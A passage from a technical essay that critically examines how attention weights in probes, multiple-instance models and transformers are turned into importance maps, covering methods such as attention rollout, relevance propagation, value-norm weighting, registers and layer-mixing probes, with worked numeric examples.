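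The weights also add up to one when the concept is absent, and a common way of plotting them makes the maps more misleading. *DTFD-MIL* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2022) follows earlier work in rescaling each slide's weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. Every healthy slide then has a patch with the maximum score, even if its weights were almost equal.

The weights also do not show how much evidence there is. Suppose that a wrong loop bound has an attention score of 3 and every other token has a score of 0. In a 20-token program with one wrong bound, that token gets 51% of the weight. With two wrong bounds, each gets 35%, so a threshold of 50% would catch the bug in the first program but miss both bugs in the second. Multiplying the weights by the number of tokens offsets their dilution in long programs, because an average weight then becomes 1, but two bugs still split the weight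 between them.

*ReaMIL* (2026) adds that highly attended patches can be redundant or partly spurious, and that the model may not reach the same prediction from them alone. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) warn that patches with low attention can contribute a lot to the prediction, and attribute this to the non-linear functions inside these models. It can also happen with a linear classifier, because a patch with a low attention weight can have a large value. The part of their model that selects patches ends in a linear classifier, so they could have computed each patch's exact contribution to that part's output, but they select the patches with the highest attention instead.

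### Merging heads and tokens

A probe with several heads produces several attention maps, and averaging them gives every head the same influence whether or not it affects the output. Suppose one head gives positions A, B and C weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and all its values are 0.1. Another head has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and values of 0, 4 and 0. The averaged weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which puts A first even though B supplies 2.01 of the total output of 2.10. If a probe sums its heads' outputs, as EleutherAI's does, summing each position's signed contributions across heads avoids this mistake.

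The ranking of patches can also depend on whether one averages before or after the softmax. *CHARTER* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) ranks patches by their scores before the softmax, and for a model with five attention branches it averages the five scores. Suppose that one branch gives patch A a weight of 0.90 and patch B a weight of 0.09, and a second branch gives A 0.01 and B 0.50. Averaging the weights ranks A above B, by 0.46 to 0.30, but averaging the scores ranks B above A because A's score in the second branch is very low.

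Programmers look for a faulty line rather than a faulty token, so token scores have to be combined. Stein and colleagues compute their bug probe's query from the program's last token. They average the resulting attention weights over the heads, add them up within each line, and rank the lines by total.

If all weights are equal, these totals depend only on how many tokens each line has. Treating every word, number and symbol as one token, the example function that adds up odd numbers has 42 tokens, 15 of them in the faulty loop line. With equal weights, the loop line scores 0.36 and the `if` line scores 0.24. A probe that has learned nothing would therefore find this bug, because the bug is on the longest line. Any test of summed weights should include a baseline that ranks lines by length.

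Averaging within lines removes this advantage but favours short lines. If each of the 15 tokens in the loop line has a weight of 0.02 and both tokens of `return total` have 0.10, the loop line ranks higher by total and the `return` line ranks higher by average. The total is the natural choice for signed contributions because it equals what the line adds to the output of a one-head probe. The summed weight is $A_S$ in the removal formula, but the effect of removing the line also depends on its average value.

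As a baseline, Stein and colleagues train a linear probe without attention on the last token of each program, apply it to every token, and rank lines in the same way. Summing such a probe's probabilities over each line would also favor long lines, because a token that carries no information still adds about 0.5.

### Instance probabilities

Most methods for replacing attention maps come from research on tissue slides. Pathologists and developers use such maps to check models and to look for new signs of disease. However, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardly anyone has investigated whether the maps are valid.

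Zhang and colleagues derive a score for each instance from Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers that average their features over all locations. Grad-CAM scores a location by multiplying each feature there by the average gradient of the class output with respect to that feature. Attention pooling is also an average if one first rescales the activations. For $K$ instances,

$$\sum_k a_k h_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat h_k, \qquad \hat h_k = K a_k h_k$$

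Grad-CAM then gives instance $k$ the following score for class $c$, where $s_c$ is the model's output for that class and $d$ runs over the numbers in an activation:

$$L_k^c = \sum_d \beta_d^c\, \hat h_{k,d}, \qquad \beta_d^c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial \hat h_{i,d}}$$

Zhang and colleagues apply a softmax over the classes to these scores and call the results instance probabilities. If the classifier is linear with weights $w_c$, every derivative is $w_{c,d}/K$, the factors of $K$ cancel, and $L_k^c = a_k\,(w_c \cdot h_k)$. This is the same signed contribution, computed for each class.

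For a probe with a single output, the instance probability is the sigmoid of $a_i u_i$, which gives 0.51, 0.77 and 0.45 for A, B and C. A probability above 0.5 means only that the signed contribution is positive. Removing the position may still raise the output, as it does for A. B's 0.77 also does not mean that 77% of positions like B contain the concept. If another piece of evidence took half of B's weight, B's probability would fall to 0.65 with no change in its activation. On a slide with thousands of patches, most weights are tiny and most probabilities are close to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues leave patches with probabilities close to 0.5 out of their maps, which they judged more accurate than attention maps. If a non-linear classifier follows the pooling, the gradient describes only small changes, so the scores $L_k^c$ need not add up to the output.

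In another experiment, they split the patches of each slide into random groups, picked patches from each group, and trained a second model to classify the slide from those patches. On CAMELYON-16, a set of lymph node slides, some with metastases, picking the patch with the highest tumour probability gave an AUC of 0.907. Picking the most attended patch gave 0.945, and picking the patches with the highest and lowest tumour probability gave 0.941. So the score that better locates tumours was worse at choosing a single patch per group for classification. One reason may be that in healthy slides the patches with the highest tumour probability were often neutral or even blank, so they carried little evidence that the tissue was healthy.

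### Additive models

Javed and colleagues change the model instead of the way one reads it. An ordinary attention model adds up the weighted activations and passes the sum through a small neural network $\psi$. An additive model passes each weighted activation through $\psi$ separately and adds up the results:

$$\text{ordinary: } \psi\Big(\sum_i a_i h_i\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } \sum_i \psi(a_i h_i)$$

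Each term $\psi(a_i h_i)$ contains one number per class, and the terms add up exactly to the model's outputs. A one-head probe with a linear classifier and zero bias is already additive, with $a_i u_i$ as its terms.

Javed and colleagues state that the terms are proportional to Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A position's Shapley value is the change in output when it joins the others, averaged over all the orders in which the positions could join. The claim holds if the attention weights stay fixed, because a position then adds the same amount whenever it joins, but it fails if the weights adjust to the positions present, as softmax weights do. With adjusting weights and an output of zero for an empty text, the Shapley values of A, B and C are −0.58, 2.72 and −1.08, which are not proportional to their contributions of 0.06, 1.2 and −0.2. "Exact" therefore means that the terms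 add up to the output, not that they predict the effect of removing a patch.

Javed and colleagues drew both kinds of map from the same additive model on CAMELYON-16 and compared them with a pathologist's outlines of the tumours. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.42 for the additive terms and 0.36 for the attention weights. The gain is modest, but it comes only from mapping a different quantity. The additive terms also helped explain why the model had misclassified a slide of papillary kidney cancer as the chromophobe type. The attention map highlighted an area of adrenal gland. The additive map showed that the model had classified this area as chromophobe cancer, while correctly classifying the papillary cancer elsewhere on the slide.

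An additive model predicts as well as an ordinary one on some tasks but not on others. In Javed and colleagues' tests, the additive version of a standard attention model had an AUC of 0.846 on CAMELYON-16, against 0.750 for the standard version, and the two differed by only 0.005 on two other datasets. They gave no error bars, and CAMELYON-16 has only 129 test slides, so I would not put much weight on the large gain. On the digit task with supporting and opposing digits, Hense and colleagues found that an additive model reached an AUC of 0.89, against 0.97 for the ordinary one. Although the additive model's terms are an exact breakdown of its output, they were a worse guide to where the evidence is, scoring 0.68 on the same paper's test of maps, against 0.93 for the best map of the ordinary model.

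### Relevance propagation

Hense and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged. They give each instance an evidence score, which can be positive or negative and may depend on the rest of the bag, and drop the assumption that every instance has a hidden label of 0 or 1.

To estimate these scores, they use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the model's inputs, starting at the last layer and working backwards. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. At an attention layer, the method treats the weights as constants. If entry $d$ of the weighted sum has relevance $R_d$, position $k$ receives

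$$R_{k,d} = \frac{a_k h_{k,d}}{\sum_i a_i h_{i,d}}\, R_d$$

In a one-head probe, $R_d$ is $v_d \sum_i a_i h_{i,d}$, so the sum cancels and $R_{k,d} = a_k v_d h_{k,d}$. Summing over $d$ gives $a_k u_k$. All three methods therefore give the signed contribution for this probe, except that Zhang and colleagues convert it into a probability. Apart from that conversion, the methods differ only if a non-linear classifier follows the pooling or further layers mix the positions before the pooling.

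Relevance propagation can handle such layers without retraining. Its main guarantee is that the scores add up to the output, apart from any bias, which isn't assigned to a position. To guarantee this, it treats the attention weights as constant, so the scores don't reflect how removing one position shifts attention to the others. A receives a score of 0.06, even though removing it would raise the output by 1.44.

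The method's advantage was largest on TransMIL, where patches exchange information through transformer layers before classification. On the task with supporting and opposing digits, relevance scores reached 0.92 on this model, while gradient × input reached 0.44, close to the 0.42 of random scores. Gradient × input did better on the simpler attention model, at 0.72. Integrated gradients, another gradient method, slightly beat relevance propagation there. On tissue slides, removing patches in order of relevance also lowered the output faster than removing them by attention.

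Scoring each patch on its own can be misleading, as one of Hense and colleagues' slides shows. They trained TransMIL to detect human papillomavirus infection in head and neck tumours. Its output for this slide was close to 0, although every patch by itself scored between 0.95 and 0.97. This could not happen in a one-head probe, because its output, apart from the bias, is a weighted average of the values and so cannot be lower than all of them. The relevance map showed evidence for infection at the edge of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist examined the edge and found a higher density of lymphocytes, a known but not universal sign of infection.

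Even a good score for each position doesn't show how the model combines the evidence from different positions, an objection that Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) raise against heatmaps in *Symb-xMIL*. In another of the digit tasks, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. If the only such pair is 2 and 3, a heatmap can highlight both digits but cannot show that each matters only because the other is present.

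## How the frozen network's own attention is read as a map

A transformer computes attention weights whether or not anyone trains a probe on it, so a researcher can draw a map from them without labels or training. A small vision transformer with 12 layers, 6 heads per layer and 197 positions computes about 2.8 million weights for one image, but a map needs only 196 numbers, one per patch. Researchers have proposed several rules for reducing the weights to a map. None fully makes up for the missing labels, because nothing ties the weights to the particular concept someone wants to find.

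### The summary token

Vision transformers usually have one position that does not correspond to any patch. This summary token collects information from the whole image, and the network's output often comes from it alone. In one head of the last layer, let $q_s$ be the summary token's query, $k_j$ the vector that the head compares with it for patch $j$ (the patch's key), and $d$ the number of entries in each. The map gives patch $j$ its attention weight:

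$$m_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_s \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

An attention probe works in nearly the same way, except that it uses the same query for every image, while the network computes a new $q_s$ for each one. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes how to segment objects by averaging the scores over the heads and applying a threshold.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) popularized these maps with DINO, a way of training image networks without labels. Two copies of a network receive different crops of the same image, and one copy learns to match the other's output. The task doesn't involve identifying objects, yet the summary token's attention in the last layer often outlines them. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60% of the attention and compared them with hand-drawn outlines.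 The overlap was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same architecture trained on class labels, and 22.0% for a random baseline.

That comparison covers only the last layer. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured the overlap at every layer. In the late layers, self-supervised networks had much better maps than label-trained networks or CLIP, which learns from images with captions. The gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. For CLIP's final layer, averaging all the patches' maps worked much better than using the summary token's map. A poor last-layer map is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot tell objects from background.

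One must also choose which attention heads to use. In DINO, different heads attend to different objects or parts of objects, and *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the maps, though visually appealing, hardly suffice to locate objects. One can pick the head that does best on a dataset, but if this is judged against object outlines, the method relies on location labels. One can also pick, for each image, the head whose mask overlaps most with the other heads' masks. With the same network, methods that ignore the summary token and compare the patches' keys with each other find objects in 61.9% to 68.8% of images on one benchmark, against 45.8% for the attention map, so the network holds information about location that the map does not show. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised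 Transformers* (2026) attributes the noise in the attention maps to the summary token's training, which rewards matching whole images rather than finding objects in them.

Even a clean map of this kind does not depend on which concept one is looking for. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle, each head gives the same single map for a search for dogs as for a search for bicycles.

### Attention rollout

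A map of the last layer leaves out what earlier layers had already moved into each word's activation and into the summary token.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets". To estimate each word's importance, they replaced it with a token for unknown words and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The summary token's attention in the last layer had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with these importance scores. The attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

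Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back to the input. Let $W^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads, in which row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to all positions. A residual connection also adds each position's previous activation to whatever attention brings in. Rollout represents it with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position takes everything from itself, and multiplies the layers together:

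$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

Take a text of two tokens, `not` and `good`, and a network with two layers that produces its output at the second token. Suppose the attention matrices are

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing in the identity and multiplying gives

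$$A^{(2)}A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.825 & 0.175 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last layer alone ranks `good` first, by 0.6 to 0.4, but rollout ranks `not` first, by 0.55 to 0.45. The 0.55 is the sum of two paths through the activations after the first layer. The path through the activation at `not` contributes 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The path through the activation at `good`, which already contained much of the information from `not`, contributes 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36.

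On the verb task, rollout from the last layer had a correlation of 0.71 with the importance scores, compared with 0.29 for that layer's raw weights. But the raw weights of the *first* layer had a correlation of 0.69, so on this network reading a different layer would have worked almost as well as rollout. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, using gradients as the measure of importance. The last-layer correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, which are too low for either method to be of much use.

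Rollout assumes that activations combine linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. It ignores the feed-forward layers between attention layers, and it gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer without measuring its actual share. The weight given to the residual connection affects the result. In the example, leaving out the identity matrix raises the value for `not` from 0.55 to 0.9. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses the method to study how information spreads between features, states that rollout describes propagation through attention and not the exact evolution of the network's activations.

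Rollout scores also have no sign, so the map doesn't show which answer a word supports. In one sentence from the verb task, the subject was "article" and the plural "systems" was a distractor. The network answered correctly, and rollout gave both words high scores, even though "article" is evidence for a singular verb and "systems" for a plural one.

In most current language models, rollout is also biased towards the start of the text, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each spreads its attention equally over itself and any earlier tokens. After two layers, rollout from the third token gives the first token a weight of 0.32 and the second 0.24. After 26 layers, the depth of Gemma-2-2b, the first token's weight is more than 0.99, even though attention was spread equally at every layer. Abnar and Zuidema warn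 of this bias and recommend first correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

They also propose attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from the output back to each token. In the `not good` example, the result is 0.65 for `not` and 0.60 for `good`. These need not add up to one, because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. In the last layer, flow agreed with the importance scores about as well as rollout did, and in the middle layers it agreed better, but its scores differ less between tokens. The computation it requires also grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling a text's length multiplies the computation by 16.

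### Weighting attention by its effect on a class

Rollout cannot give a dog map and a bicycle map for the same photograph, because it never uses the network's output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, bring the output in. They start from the class they want to explain and work backwards, calculating two quantities for every attention weight. The gradient $\nabla A$ is the rate at which the class output would rise if that weight rose. The relevance $R$ is the share of the class output that relevance propagation assigns to the weight. They multiply the two, set negative products to zero, average over heads $h$, and then proceed as in rollout:

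$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\Big[\big(\nabla A_h^{(l)} \odot R_h^{(l)}\big)^{+}\Big], \qquad C = \bar A^{(L)}\bar A^{(L-1)}\cdots \bar A^{(1)}$$

The map is the summary token's row of $C$, laid out on the grid of patches. A head that attends strongly to the bicycle but has no effect on the "dog" output now adds nothing to the dog map.

The relevance step is more complicated here than in the multiple instance models of Hense and colleagues, who treat attention weights as constants. Chefer and colleagues want a relevance score for the weights themselves, so they have to divide relevance between the weights and the vectors the weights multiply. The standard rule then no longer preserves total relevance. At residual connections it does preserve the total, but the individual shares can become very large. For example, inputs of 148 and −147 sum to 1, but the rule assigns them relevance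 of 148 and −147. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares in both cases to keep them bounded.

To test the maps, they masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs from the highest score to the lowest and tracked the network's accuracy, which should fall quickly if the map has found the pixels that matter. The area under the accuracy curve was 24.0 for raw last-layer attention, 20.1 for rollout and 17.0 for their method. Using only the last layer, but keeping the gradients and relevance, gave 18.0. So most of the improvement over raw attention comes from weighting by the effect on the output, and tracing the information back through the layers adds fairly little.

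Chefer and colleagues' method doesn't remove negative contributions in the simplest case, although they say it does. Suppose a network consists of one attention head whose output is $f = \sum_i a_i u_i$. The gradient for weight $a_i$ is $u_i$, and its relevance is proportional to $a_i u_i / f$. Their product is proportional to $a_i u_i^2 / f$, so when $f$ is positive, evidence against the class also gets a positive score. For positions A, B and C in the earlier example, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.1, 4 and −2, the scores are in the ratio 0.006 to 4.8 to 0.4, so C ranks above A even though it counts against the concept.

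In a deep network, the gradient and the relevance of a weight can have different signs, so this need not happen everywhere. Chefer and colleagues also tried using the attention weight in place of the gradient, which would keep the sign in the one-head case. This version did slightly worse on the masking test, at 18.2. The result is some evidence that squaring does little harm on photographs with one main object, which may contain little opposing evidence to mistake for support. A text with arguments on both sides is a harder case.

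Chefer and colleagues later extended the approach to networks that combine images with text and networks with separate encoders and decoders, according to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026).

### Weighting attention by the length of a vector

A cheaper correction does without gradients and looks at what each position passes on. For one head, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the vector that position $i$ receives as

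$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f$ is the transformation that the head applies to an activation before passing it on. They replace the weight with the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. A position with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.5 scores 0.4, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a length of 6 scores 1.2. The attention map ranks the two positions the other way round.

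In one head of BERT, a language model with 144 heads, the longest transformed vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. More importantly, length is related to attention weight for separator tokens, which mark where one passage ends and another begins. Earlier research had found that these tokens receive very large attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between their weight and length. Heads that give separators more weight tend to have shorter transformed vectors for them, so separators contribute little. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06.

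Frequent words such as "the" also have shorter transformed vectors than rarer words, but their attention weights are about the same. An attention map of BERT therefore overstates the contribution of separators and common words, and value-norm weighting corrects for this.

Scoring vectors by length assumes that a long vector makes a large difference, but this can be wrong. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, yet each still gets a high score. And if later layers depend on only one direction of the sum, a long vector at right angles to it has no effect on the output. For a one-head probe, the signed contribution $a_i u_i$ avoids both mistakes because it measures the vector along the direction that the classifier uses. Inside a network there is usually no single such direction, so length serves as a proxy for the vector's effect on later layers.

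### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are an example of a more general pattern. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), transformers trained on text or images tend to produce activation vectors with unusually large norms at a few positions, and the other positions give them excessive attention. Researchers call these positions attention sinks.

One explanation is that softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere even when the text contains nothing relevant to it. If one position passes on almost nothing, the head can attend to it with little effect on the output. Kobayashi and colleagues regard the short separator vectors as support for this explanation. A sink can have a long activation and a short transformed vector because the head's matrices can map vectors in that direction close to zero.

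In a single-layer map, a sink that takes 70% of the weight is easy to correct for by dropping it and rescaling the rest. Rollout makes the problem worse because the sink takes another share in every layer. Suppose the first token of a text attends only to itself and receives 60% of every other token's attention. After allowing for the residual connection, each layer moves 30% of the remaining weight to the first token, so after 12 layers the first token holds 98.6% of the rollout. Dropping it then leaves 1.4% to distinguish all the others.

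### Artefact patches and registers

Images have no separators, so a vision transformer has to use something else. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, gives better features for most purposes, but its attention maps have bright spots in featureless parts of the background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to patches with extremely long activations. In the largest DINOv2 network, 2.37% of patches had an output activation longer than 150, while most of the others were between 0 and 100. The long activations appear around layer 15 of 40, only in the larger networks, and only after a third of the training. They occur in patches that look like their neighbours, such as sky or wall.

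To find out what these patches hold, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation of a single patch:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary patch | Artefact patch | Summary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

An artefact patch has lost much of the information about its location, but one can identify an aircraft from it almost as well as from the summary token. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image.

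These patches therefore differ from attention sinks that carry no information. Value-norm weighting should reduce the weight of a separator, whose value vector is short, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a patch that passes on useful information about the whole image. Such patches could also make a trained attention probe's map misleading. A probe trained to recognise aircraft from DINOv2's activations would benefit from attending to one of these patches in the sky, and its map would then mark the sky regardless of where the aircraft is.

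Darcet and colleagues propose giving the network somewhere else to store such information. They add a few extra positions, called registers, to the input during training and discard them at the output. The long activations then appear in the registers instead of the patches. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but they settled on four, which increase computation by less than 2%.

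The evidence that registers improve attention maps is mostly visual. The numbers come from LOST, which locates objects by comparing patch features, so they measure those features and not the summary token's map. Adding registers raised the share of images in which LOST found an object from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2, and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, which was trained on class labels. For OpenCLIP, which was trained on captions, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST used OpenCLIP's values, which do not show the artefacts found in its queries and keys, so registers had little to correct. The original DINO, which has no artefacts, reached 61.9%.

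Registers also have a drawback for studying a frozen network, because they require training a new one, whose maps do not explain the original. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* avoids this by finding the neurons that create the long activations and editing their output while the network runs, which mimics registers without changing the parameters. However, the edit changes the computation, so the cleaner map describes the edited network, and one should check that this network still gives the same answers as the original.

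It is not settled how many networks need registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the question across architectures. Because activations differ in length from one network to another, it replaces the fixed limit of 150 with a relative one and counts the longest 2% in each network as outliers. This makes networks comparable, but it also means that every network has outliers by definition, even one whose longest activations are ordinary. The paper therefore compares the similarity distributions of the outlier patches and the rest to see whether the two groups behave differently.

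Removing artefact patches does not guarantee a good map. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) describes a separate problem, in which the patches' activations grow increasingly similar to the summary token's over long runs of DINO-style training, and local detail fades. It also describes a remedy, an extra training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network, from before the detail was lost. Like registers, this objective has to be part of the training.

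### Learning the rule from marked words

Rollout, gradient weighting and value-norm weighting are fixed formulas chosen by hand. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a small network, ExpNet, to find the formula. ExpNet works on frozen BERT classifiers and uses only the last layer's attention. For each token, it receives 24 numbers: the attention weights from the summary token to that token, and from that token to the summary token, in each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a probability that the token is important, and the whole network has 417 parameters.

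ExpNet needs labels for individual tokens, which coarse labels do not provide. For hate speech, Mihaila used words that people had marked as reasons for a label. For film reviews and a set of ungrammatical sentences, a language model marked the training texts and people marked the test texts. To reduce dependence on such labels, Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, so its training included no marked words from the task it had to explain. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of marked words that a method finds with the share of its chosen words that were marked.

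| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance (later version) | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

On film reviews, rollout did much worse than random marking, and worse than the single layer it is meant to improve on. On grammar, every established method Mihaila tried did worse than random marking.

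The comparison favours ExpNet, though, because it can mark any number of tokens, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number per text: 3 for film reviews, 15 for grammar and 9 for hate speech. On grammar, all the established methods scored between 0.32 and 0.36, which is surprisingly close for such different formulas. This would happen if 15 tokens covered most of a typical sentence, since the ranking would then hardly matter. When Mihaila compared the rankings without a cut-off, ExpNet was best on film reviews, but some gradient-based methods were slightly better on the other two tasks. So part of ExpNet's advantage comes from having learned how many tokens to mark.

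The learned combination isn't always the best either. On hate speech, a version that used only the attention from each token to the summary token scored 0.503, against 0.473 for the full ExpNet. This is surprising because those weights control what each token takes from the summary token, rather than the reverse. In the last layer they cannot affect BERT's answer, since the classifier reads only the summary token, but they can still correlate with the words people mark.

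Mihaila trained ExpNet to produce plausible maps, and accepts that its explanations align with annotators' reasoning. Mihaila trained and tested it only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, but it can also be run on texts that BERT misclassified. If BERT calls a harmless post hateful, ExpNet may highlight the words that people usually mark in hateful posts, whether or not BERT used them.

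## How a concept is traced to layers and attention heads

Some researchers trace a concept to parts of the network by training a probe that learns a weight for each layer. Others rank attention heads by how closely their output matches the concept.

### One weight per layer

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, trained probes on frozen language models to label parts of sentences, for instance to recognise that "strawberry ice cream" is what someone eats. The probe receives only the activations of the labelled words, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come from the network. For BERT and GPT, they gave the probe either the top layer's activations together with the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) or a weighted mixture of all layers. The mixture improved F1 by 1 to 3 points on average. They attribute the improvement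 to the intermediate layers containing the most relevant information.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, then used the mixing weights to measure where BERT holds each kind of linguistic information. Counting the word embeddings as layer 0, the probe receives for each token $i$

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

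Training fits $\gamma$ and the scores $a^{(0)}, \dots, a^{(L)}$ along with the rest of the probe. Every token of every text gets the same layer weights because these scores are constants, whereas an attention probe computes its scores from the activations. The average layer under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, is the task's "centre of gravity".

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech appeared earliest in the sequence of layers, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). Older language software ran these steps in roughly the same order.

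The centre of gravity doesn't show how spread out the weights are. It is 12 both when layers 0 to 24 have equal weights and when layer 12 has all the weight. For two of the semantic tasks, the weights were close to equal, so their centres of gravity don't single out a layer.

Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each added layer improved the score. Suppose F1 is 80 with word embeddings alone, rises to 90 when layer 3 is added, and rises to 94 when layer 12 is added. The average layer, weighted by improvement, is (3 × 10 + 12 × 4)/14 = 5.6. A mixing probe might still put all its weight on layer 12 if the activations there are enough for both the easy and the hard cases. On BERT, the largest improvements typically came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The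 two measures agree on the general order of the tasks but can place the same task at quite different depths.

### Weights that change with the text

Fixed weights average over texts that the network may process differently. If a concept becomes readable at layer 4 in half the texts and at layer 20 in the other half, a probe that splits its weight equally between those layers has a centre of gravity of 12, even though the concept doesn't become readable at layer 12 in either group. Tenney and colleagues found individual sentences that departed from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", their probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then identified it as the thing that got smoked, and only then labelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The higher-level decision about its role therefore came before the final lower-level decision about its type.

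In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) introduced GridLoc, a probe whose weights depend on the input and cover token positions as well as layers. Later work on finding bugs uses GridLoc as a baseline. Niu, Lu and Penn also accounted for training rounds and random seeds. They concluded that the claimed separation of linguistic tasks by layer lacks conclusive support, and that other regularities in BERT are stronger than the ordering by depth. BERT could still be organised along linguistic lines, but layer numbers would describe that organisation poorly.

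Results from other networks are mixed. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, although the weights had several peaks and no single layer held all the important information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) computed centres of gravity for GPT-2 from the attention heads that mattered to each task, keeping 96 of the 144 heads. With conventional probes, semantic roles, phrases and coreference had lower centres of gravity than parts of speech. Using prompts instead of a trained classifier gave yet another order. This doesn't refute the original finding, because GPT-2 is a different network from BERT, but the order should not depend on the probing method if it is a property of the network. The evidence supports a loose tendency for syntax to become readable before meaning in BERT-like models, but not a fixed order of processing.

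### Probes that attend over layers

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) treats layers the way an attention probe treats tokens. The method takes the activations at the last token of a language model's answer, one per layer, and reduces each to 128 numbers. A transformer with one or two layers processes this sequence. An extra summary position attends over the sequence, and a linear classifier uses that position's output to predict whether the answer is false.

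On sampled answers from five language models, this probe beat a linear probe on the last layer by between 0.2 and 3.1 points of AUC. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of attention, since the linear probe had no access to earlier layers. An ablation on Llama-7B comes closer by comparing attention with a probe that joined the shortened activations of all layers into one vector. The joining probe did slightly better on both question-answering datasets, at 82.7 against 82.0 and 87.0 against 86.6. On unfamiliar topics, where Suresh and colleagues argue that attention helps, all the probes in the ablation scored between 50.9 and 57.5 (chance is 50), and most of the differences between attention and joining were within the spread across random seeds.

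The probe therefore shows that several layers can help, but not which ones. Suresh and colleagues leave each layer's role to future work. The probe's attention weights would also be hard to interpret because it has two transformer layers, so the position for layer 12 has already taken in information from other layers before the summary position attends to it. Attention rollout tries to solve the same problem for words instead of layers.

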